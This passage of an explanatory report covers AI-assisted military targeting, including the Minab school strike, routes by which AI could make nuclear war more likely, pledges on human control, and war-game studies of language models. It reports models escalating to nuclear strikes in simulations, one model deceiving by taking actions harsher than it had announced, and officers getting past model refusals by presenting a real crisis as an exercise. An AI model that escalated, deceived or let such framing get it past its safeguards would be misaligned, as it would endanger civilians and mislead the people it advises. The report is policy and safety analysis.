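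Press reports go further, but they disagree. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets that day, though that figure may be the number of targets hit. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Claude for "target identification". The *New York Times* (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify "points of interest". The difference may be small if analysts turn most of those points into targets.

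The most disputed strike came on the first day of the war, February 28, when Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of October 23, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

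The fullest account of the inquiry is a Bloomberg investigation that relies on anonymous officials and ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The walls and entrances that separated the school from the base seem to have been in place by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder reported that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

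The site was therefore entered into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials couldn't explain why. Palantir said that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

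If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission, the kind the West Point experiment couldn't measure.

Other safeguards had weakened. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, the Los Angeles Times reported, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but weren't compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

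Some sources reject the idea that AI caused the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that the compound was probably on a target list Americans had built up over decades and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. This fits reasonably well with Bloomberg's account, in which people kept the wrong record, the software moved it up the list, and other people trusted the result. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out, none of the reporting establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

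In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), published on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, says the mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building and hadn't hit it by accident while attacking the base. The strike could still have resulted from outdated data, because a planner can deliberately target a building while wrongly believing it is military. But the mission said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", so it doesn't treat the old data as an excuse.

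### The case that AI can reduce civilian harm

The Minab strike is also an argument for using more AI. Comparing old and new satellite images is tedious work that software does well, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies. One person familiar with the feature told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures, and nobody has published how many bad targets it misses.

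People also make deadly targeting mistakes without AI. In August 2021, American forces misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, mentions that strike and argues that the problem at Minab wasn't whether the targeting process included AI. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

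There is stronger evidence that AI reduces the labour needed for targeting than that it reduces harm to civilians. With Maven, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. An army could use the labour it saves to examine each target more carefully or to attack more targets. If AI halves the error rate but the army strikes four times as many targets, the number of mistaken strikes doubles.

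The United States attacked Iran quickly and on a huge scale after cutting the staff who look for civilians. Another government could choose to use the technology differently. To show that AI made the campaign safer, analysts would need to compare civilian deaths per strike with and without AI, for similar targets and weapons. No such comparison seems to be public.

### When a targeting error becomes a wider danger

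Almost all targeting errors harm only people near the point of impact. Even the error at Minab, one of the worst American targeting errors in decades, did far less harm than a global catastrophe would. Assessments of catastrophic risk shouldn't treat a rise in such errors as a rise in the danger of human extinction or nuclear war, although the errors are a good reason to regulate the technology.

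A mistaken strike can have much wider effects if it hits a nuclear-armed state. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. American officials blamed a faulty method of locating the intended target and databases that still had the embassy at its old address. China rejected the explanation, and protesters attacked American diplomatic buildings in Chinese cities. The crisis passed, but the two countries weren't at war and had time to talk.

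In a war between nuclear powers, such an accident would become more likely as the number of strikes grew. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of strikes are mistakes and that the enemy takes one in a thousand of those mistakes for an attack on its nuclear forces. An army that attacked 1,000 targets would make ten mistakes and have about a 1% chance of causing such an incident. If it attacked 13,000 targets, as the United States did in Iran, it would make 130 mistakes and the chance would rise to about 12%.

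That calculation treats each mistake as independent, but mistakes from shared software often aren't. If a model wrongly classifies one type of communications site, it may do so everywhere that type appears. The enemy could then lose a dozen similar sites in a day and would have good reason to think the attacks were deliberate.

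## Could AI make nuclear war more likely?

AI might raise the chance of nuclear war in five ways, none of which requires a machine to launch a weapon by itself. One is mistaken strikes on sites that serve an enemy's nuclear forces. A dozen mistaken strikes in one day would be far more dangerous if some of them hit such sites. The other four are false alarms, bad advice to leaders, less time to decide, and deception during a crisis.

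The Institute for Security and Technology notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) that nuclear forces have relied on automation for decades, and it expects their use of newer machine learning to grow. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, American nuclear command has five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will arrive first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools, which belong to monitoring and decision-making.

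The Pentagon doesn't seem to treat nuclear uses of AI as urgent. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, say in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that these uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The one current nuclear use they mention is protecting command networks from cyberattack. They are judging a very secret field from outside, so they could be missing something.

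### False alarms in early warning

In the simplest scenario, a satellite detects a flash of heat and software classifies it as a missile. Officers accept the classification, and a leader has a few minutes to decide whether to fire back before the warheads land.

Computers already detect and track possible launches for the United States, but human operators interpret the results, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. The use of machine learning for this work is at an earlier stage. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for the armed forces, has announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data. Software that could declare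 an attack without a person's agreement is still conjecture.

An officer's doubt about a warning has mattered before. On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and it gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, ground radar showed nothing, and he knew the satellite system had gone into service with faults. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning if he had passed it on as genuine, so he may not have been the last barrier to a war.

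Petrov distrusted his system partly because it was unreliable. Officers with a better system would have less reason to doubt its alerts, which could cancel out the benefit of fewer false alerts. Suppose a warning system produces ten false alerts a year and staff fail to recognise 1% of them as errors. If AI cut the alerts to two but staff then failed to recognise 5%, they would still mistake a false alert for a real attack once every ten years on average.

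| Warning system | False alerts a year | Chance that staff miss the error | Uncaught alerts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| With AI, staff equally careful | 2 | 1% | 0.02 |
| With AI, staff more trusting | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |

Without AI, a false alert gets past the staff about once in ten years. With AI and equally careful staff, this happens once in 50 years, but if greater trust raises the miss rate to 10%, it happens once in five years. The break-even point is a miss rate of 5%. Governments don't publish the real rates, and the West Point experiment on identifying aircraft can't supply them. A military could measure its own rate by slipping realistic false alerts into exercises, but staff who know they are in an exercise may be more suspicious than usual.

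A false alert that isn't caught at first must still pass other checks before it could lead to war. The United States looks for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and ground radars, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. A program that interprets both sets of data could weaken this protection. For example, if false satellite and radar alerts coincide by chance in one case out of 1,000, but a flaw in the shared program produces both together in one case out of 20, double false alarms become 50 times as common.

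The least plausible step in this chain is the last one, in which a leader orders a nuclear attack based on a warning alone. That is easier to imagine in the second week of a war, when missiles are already landing and everyone expects worse, than in peacetime.

### Advice to leaders

AI could also mislead a government about what a rival intends. A model might interpret troop movements as preparation for a nuclear attack and present this as fairly certain. If a leader's staff can't see how it reached that conclusion, the leader may act on it. Agahi warns that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat.

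US Strategic Command wants to use AI for analysis but says it won't let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In August 2024 its commander at the time, General Anthony Cotton, said that American strategic forces prohibit using AI to authorise nuclear operations but that China and Russia might not, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* reports that he argued AI can give leaders more "decision space". He also promised that his headquarters would never have a WOPR, the computer that takes over the American arsenal in the film *WarGames*, according to Warrior Maven's *Pentagon STRATCOM Commander Says Humans Will Control Nuclear Weapons*.

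His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI among the Pentagon's modernisation efforts at the command's 2026 symposium, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. In remarks that Puresource News reposted without a date, he said the command would be "very deliberate" about the technology it used for nuclear forces and would keep a human in the loop.

None of these statements rules out giving a commander an AI summary of the enemy's intentions. There is no public evidence that a model already advises anyone on nuclear use. The plan to put frontier models on the Pentagon's classified networks would make such advice easier to get, perhaps before anyone had written a policy for it. The scenario in which a model persuades a president to launch is conjecture. Language models have often chosen escalation in simulated crises, but no leader was relying on their advice.

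A president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons will probably consult people as well as software, so AI is more plausible as an indirect influence than as a direct persuader. For example, an analyst might use a model to summarise 500 intercepted messages, a colleague might copy two sentences from the summary into a briefing, and an adviser might repeat them to the president as the view of the intelligence agencies. By then, nobody in the room may know that software wrote the sentences, so nobody would think to ask how often it gets such things wrong.

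### Less time to decide

Critics of military AI often argue that it will leave leaders too little time to decide. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that speakers at the 2026 Nuclear Ban Forum made this argument. Cotton's phrase "decision space" implies that AI will give leaders more time, and both views could be right.

AI could give leaders more time to decide how to respond to a missile warning by speeding up its assessment, though the missile's flight time would stay the same. A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine nearby can take much less. Suppose a leader has 25 minutes between detection and impact, and officers need ten of them to assess the warning. If AI cuts the assessment to four minutes, the leader gains six. The gain disappears if the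 government changes its procedures to require a decision six minutes earlier. A government might do this if it fears losing its command posts or communications in the first minutes of an attack.

Pressure to use nuclear weapons is more likely to come from the conventional war that precedes the decision. A nuclear power under attack at the speed of the American campaign in Iran would have to work out within hours whether the enemy was destroying its army or preparing to destroy its nuclear weapons. Diplomats can't easily arrange a ceasefire in that time.

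Militaries already use AI to speed up conventional targeting, while faster nuclear procedures are still an aim. Air Force and Space Force officers have said that AI could speed up decisions and help orders arrive quickly and securely, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. It is conjecture that each side's faster software would force the other to speed up its nuclear decisions, and such a spiral would depend on leaders giving up minutes of decision time that they could have kept.

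### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Second-strike forces are often hard to find, because submarines hide underwater and many land-based missiles move on trucks. If AI helped an enemy find these forces, it could threaten them with conventional weapons. A state that feared this might spread out its missiles, give local commanders authority to fire, or launch first while it still could.

Attacks on communications could have the same effect by accident if a radar, satellite or command post serves both conventional and nuclear forces.

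The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* focuses on "left of launch" operations, which stop a missile before it takes off, for example through a cyberattack. The magazine traces the term to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, and cites contracts and officials' statements to argue that the AI behind the Iran campaign is on its way to the nuclear arsenal. The campaign is good evidence that AI can help find and attack large numbers of targets, but weak evidence about a nuclear opponent, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

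This route has the firmest basis in existing systems, since armed forces already use Maven and similar software in combat. Left-of-launch operations are partly in planning and partly secret. A successful disarming strike on a major nuclear power is conjecture. But the danger arises even if the attacker isn't capable of one, as long as the other side believes that it might be.

A state with that belief still has reason not to fire nuclear weapons first, because doing so would invite the retaliation it most fears. It has safer options, such as sending more submarines to sea or building more missiles, but these also carry risks. A missile in a forest whose crew has authority to fire is harder to destroy than one in a known silo, but it is also harder to control.

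### Deception in a crisis

In the remaining chain, someone fakes a video of a leader announcing an attack or forges an order to troops. The fake spreads, officials believe it or feel public pressure to respond, and the other side reacts to their response.

Fakes of this kind already circulate during conflicts. When India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought in May 2025, a deepfake appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. Several Indian news outlets reported it as real. The fighting ended within days, and there is no sign that the video influenced either government's nuclear forces.

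A forged video is very unlikely to set off a launch directly. Launch orders travel over protected channels with secret codes, and a government that sees an alarming clip can check it against its own satellites and spies. Forged orders or false sensor data inside a nuclear command network would be far more dangerous, but an attacker would first have to break in. There is no public evidence that anyone has used AI to do this.

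Fakes could do more harm by making real messages less believable. In a crisis, a president may go on television to say that an explosion was an accident. If the rival's officials have seen hundreds of convincing forgeries that month, they may ignore a statement that could have calmed them. Governments add to this problem. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Russia and China have used deepfakes in disinformation campaigns and that the American president has personally shared AI-generated videos. Private hotlines between capitals help if leaders use them and trust the voice at the other end.

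### The case that AI could lower the risk

Leaders are more likely to fire early if they distrust their warning systems or doubt that their orders will get through. AI could help with both problems. According to Agahi, software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier missiles, and could look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest a broken instrument. The second use may be more valuable because technical failures have caused several past false alarms. Checking the equipment also gives officers a reason to doubt a warning, which they have less reason to question once software has rated it for them.

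Better defences against hackers would make it harder to forge or block orders. AI might also help inspectors verify disarmament, for example by searching satellite images for undeclared missile sites. These benefits are mostly as speculative as the dangers. Northrop Grumman's software was meant to reduce false missile tracks, but no public test shows by how much.

The strongest reason for calm is that hidden weapons remain hard to find. Suppose a satellite spots a missile truck, which then drives away at 40 kilometres an hour. After half an hour it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If AI cuts the time between sighting and strike to ten minutes, the area shrinks ninefold, to about 140 square kilometres, but the truck may still be in a tunnel, under trees or next to a decoy. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against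 Iraq's mobile Scud missiles and their launch sites, and a later US Air Force study found no firm proof that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Sensors have become much better since then, so this record doesn't establish what AI could do today.

Submarines are even harder to find. A day after it was last detected, a submarine moving quietly at ten kilometres an hour could be anywhere in about 180,000 square kilometres of sea, roughly half the area of Germany. AI can pick faint sounds out of noise, but only if a sensor is close enough to record them. So far, experts discuss a "transparent" ocean, in which no submarine can hide, as a possible future capability, for instance on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

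An attacker would also have to find nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons. If it had a 90% chance of locating each of 12 submarines at sea, and each search were independent, it would find all 12 only 28% of the time. A single surviving submarine can carry 16 or more missiles, most of them with several warheads. No sane government would attack at those odds, but the other side can't see how well the attacker's software works and, if frightened, may assume it can find every submarine.

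### What governments have promised

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had publicly agreed to this with the United States, and Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. Other governments have made similar promises, but the wording varies in an important way.

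| Who | When | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| France and the United Kingdom | Long-standing policy | "All actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions |
| United States and China | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN General Assembly | December 2025 | Nuclear command systems, including those with AI |
| Pentagon official | February 2026 | Decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons |
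| India | October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

The Franco-British wording is much broader than the American and Chinese wording because it also covers the information that leaders receive. The United States joined France and Britain in using the broader wording in 2022. The promise that an official gave *The Washington Post* in February 2026, quoted in the wiki article *Nuclear command and control*, mentions only the decision itself, though this may just be shorthand in a statement to a newspaper. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India made its promise in a UN debate on October 19.

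American law adds little. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The provision sets no penalty. A 2023 bill would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress didn't pass it. The president can order a launch without anyone else's consent, so human control could consist of one person's judgement.

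The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes furthest. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until all nuclear weapons are eliminated, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying how they would ensure this. However, General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't legally binding.

Every nuclear-armed state voted against the UN resolution or abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026) in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. The resolution passed in committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on December 1 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, the United Nations reported. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain,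 France, Israel and North Korea.

Britain and France thus opposed a text that approvingly quotes their own policy, perhaps because they disliked its call for disarmament more than its rules on AI. The American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI, which it saw as a step towards a "global governance regime". A year later, on December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

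### What a promise of human control leaves open

A leader can keep full control over the decision and still base it on a false alarm or a bad summary. The American and Chinese promise doesn't cover either problem, and it doesn't specify how much time the leader must have or whether they must be able to see the raw data.

"Control" can also mean different things. The officers quoted in The War Zone want humans "in or at least on the loop", and a person on the loop only has to be able to stop the system. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering*, which is about military AI in general, recommends switching between such arrangements as the pace of events and the risk of escalation change. That flexibility makes sense for missile defence, but in a nuclear force it could leave human control loosest in a fast-moving crisis,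 when errors would be most dangerous.

A person could also approve a launch long before it happens. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to send launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership, and Russia reportedly still has it. By most accounts, officials must first switch it on, and a small crew then makes the final decision. A government that replaced the crew with software could still claim that a human had made the decision by turning the system on.

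None of the promises limits the use of AI in conventional attacks on nuclear forces, although this is the route to nuclear war that depends most on systems already used in combat. A rival also can't verify a promise about software. Satellites can be used to count missile silos but not to check what a program inside a bunker does, and the program's owner could change it overnight.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. For systems close to nuclear decisions, the Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review, auditable logs, and tests of how people behave when they use the software. A government could adopt these measures alone and would have good reason to, because it would suffer from its own false alarms. But rivals would still have to trust its claim that the safeguards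 worked.

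## Do language models escalate crises in war games?

A war game is an exercise in which players take sides in an imaginary conflict and make decisions under fixed rules. Several research groups have replaced the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the most alarming result, from Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind for use on a battlefield, in 95% of games. IMD cited this result when it moved its clock in March 2026, but the figure depends heavily on the rules of Payne's game.

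### The rules and the results

Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play war games between two fictional nuclear powers, with one model leading each side. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear warheads and the other had a larger army. The seven scenarios included a race for rare minerals and a rival's plot to overthrow the government.

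On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, announced what they intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could react to the other's choice. Of the 30 available actions, eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one sent all forces back to their starting positions. The other 21 ran from diplomatic protests through conventional war to nuclear threats, tactical strikes and finally "strategic nuclear war", an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

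The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths didn't affect the score. Payne also added accidents to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a warning, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher, never a milder one.

| Model | Reached the level of a tactical strike | Reached the level of a threat against cities | Reached strategic nuclear war |
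|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that Payne was surprised by how easily the models took to deception. Claude usually kept its word when the stakes were low, but most of its more aggressive actions went further than it had announced. However, the game encourages bluffing because the models announce a move and choose their action separately.

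Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, always when GPT-5.2 faced Gemini. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, a final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned each choice into an attack on cities. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, rightly concentrates on this rule, because without it there would have been one strategic attack instead of three.

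### What the 95% figure counts

A game counts as nuclear use if either side reaches the level of a tactical strike at least once, and 20 of the 21 games met that threshold. But two of the actions above that level, a demand for surrender while targeting major cities and a last warning, are only threats, so a game can count even if no one fires a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat without anyone having used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and nobody fired later, the share with actual use would be 17 out of 21, or 81%. Accidents could lower the share of deliberate use further, since they can turn a threat into a strike.

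King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives 95% as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes, while Axios and IMD give it as the share in which models used nuclear weapons. Both versions have some basis in the paper, because both sides also made nuclear signals in 95% of games.

Counting by game also produces a much higher number than counting by move. If *p* is the chance of nuclear use on any one move, and a game has *n* moves, then:

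**Chance of at least one use in the game = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

An average game lasted about 16 turns, or 32 moves. If each move had an independent 9% chance of nuclear use, 95% of games that long would include it. Real moves aren't independent, but 9% is close to what happened. The models made about 650 moves, and the paper's counts imply that at most 70 of them, about 11%, reached the level of a tactical strike, so the models stayed below that level most of the time. This is only mildly reassuring, since one nuclear strike in a real crisis would be a disaster however many milder moves came before it.

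### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Claude escalated about as far in both kinds of game, but against other models it won all six games without a deadline and only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive under a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached the level of a tactical strike in 17% of its games and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. Payne suspects that safety training, in which human raters reward a model for harmless answers, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that enough pressure can overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

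The scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, the models read that a nuclear attack was imminent and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." A model that crosses the nuclear threshold after reading this is following its instructions. The race for minerals is a better test of deadlines, because losing it meant economic decline rather than destruction. GPT-5.2 still crossed the nuclear threshold in both of its games in that scenario, so the deadline or the winner-takes-all rule probably had an effect.

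### Earlier experiments

Worries about escalation by language models go back at least to Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and diplomatic decisions for simulated nations, while another model worked out the consequences. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and in patterns the researchers could not predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare.

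The 2024 and 2026 games had different rules, and the 95% figure counts whole games, so the jump from "rare" to 95% does not show that models have become more warlike.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and national security experts played a two-move crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do. Payne's summary that models were "significantly more aggressive than human participants" is stronger than these mixed results support.

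### Rebuttals and newer tests

Panda and Reddie, specialists in nuclear policy and war gaming, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games between language models provide data about the models but little evidence of how people would fight a nuclear war. They aren't surprised that the models escalate, because the public text used to train them contains far more about escalating a crisis than about ending one or accepting defeat. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve. To deter enemies, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials voice their doubts in private.

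The closest thing to a replication suggests that escalation comes from the game instead. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes tests by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first test, the players avoided war, although they set off nuclear demonstrations. In the second, the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, the analysts told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

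League and Dawson ran each test only a few times. Their players could also write any move instead of picking from a menu, so it is unclear whether the first two tests stayed peaceful because the players had no goal or because they had no menu. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs with a single model could separate these causes.

Neither the training data nor the rules of the game can explain escalation by itself. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in some of Payne's games and launched nuclear strikes in others, with the same training data behind it each time. Models also behaved very differently under the same rules. In the scenario where a state's allies were watching for weakness, Claude's game against Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

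In the largest test so far, models gave advice instead of playing. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 escalation scenarios involving real nuclear-armed states and asked eight models to recommend one of five options in each. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and nearly all of these were threats. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%).

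Two of the five options were nuclear, so a model that answered at random would have picked one of them 40% of the time. Every model chose them much less often, even though two-thirds of the prompts contained extra sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

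*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested the other extreme, a scenario with almost no reason for restraint. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest with an enemy that couldn't retaliate. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win, and it didn't mention civilians. When prompted in English, GPT-5.2 launched in every run, even when its side was certain to win anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation.

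| Study | Models | Scenario | Human baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 | Simulated nations | None | All escalated at first; nuclear attacks were rare |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Models from 2024 or earlier | US–China crisis, no nuclear options | National security experts | Agreement on about half of 21 actions |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Two fictional nuclear powers, 21 games | None | 95% of games reached the level of a tactical strike |
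| League and Dawson | Not named | Border dispute between nuclear powers, a few runs per test | None | Nuclear strikes only after one side got an explicit goal |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 escalation scenarios with real states | None | Nuclear threat or use in 8–23% of answers |
| Touchent | Nine, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | One final move against a defenceless enemy | None | 0–100% launches in English, depending on model and situation |

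### From the game to a real crisis

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies. In one, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in at most 23% of its answers. In another, it launched in every English run. In the third, it went from restraint to nuclear strikes when there was a deadline. Saying that GPT-5.2 "tends to escalate" therefore means little without saying which game it was playing.

Much smaller changes also affect what models do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs in which Touchent told it that its side was already winning. Adding an instruction to write out its analysis in English raised this to 93%, while giving it the original prompt in Japanese lowered it to zero. Jensen and colleagues ran each of their escalation prompts five times without changing the wording, and only 43% got the same answer every time.

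The choice of scenarios limits the 95% figure more than the small number of games does. If Payne's 21 games were a random sample of possible crises, the true share would very probably be above 75%. But one researcher wrote all seven scenarios and designed each to put leaders under pressure, so playing more games with them would make the figure more precise without showing whether it holds for other crises. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings.

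The models may also act differently in a game than they would in a real crisis, as people do. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game. War games may therefore exaggerate the danger, since a model might refuse a real request. But the refusals may also offer little protection, because military staff often plan by playing games, and an officer could get past a refusal by calling a real crisis an exercise.

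All three developers have since replaced the models in Payne's study with newer ones. His results might not apply to the new models, since even models of the same generation from one company can differ greatly. When neither side was ahead in Touchent's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none.

The biggest gap is that no humans played Payne's scenarios. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, nonetheless reported that models use nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans "in the same scenario". People might also escalate in a game that rewards aggression and doesn't count the dead. League and Dawson note that war games push human players towards action more than real life does.

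Some newer studies do compare models with people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives models the same briefings and options that people received in crisis exercises. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland and compares the behavior of eight models with that of governments in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. Neither comparison can show what leaders would do in a nuclear war, because two nuclear powers have never fought one.

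### When the model only advises

Payne points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A model playing a head of state in a war game has a goal, an enemy and the authority to fire. Military staff would more likely use a model to summarise reports, draft options or predict what the other side will do, and a person could reject its work.

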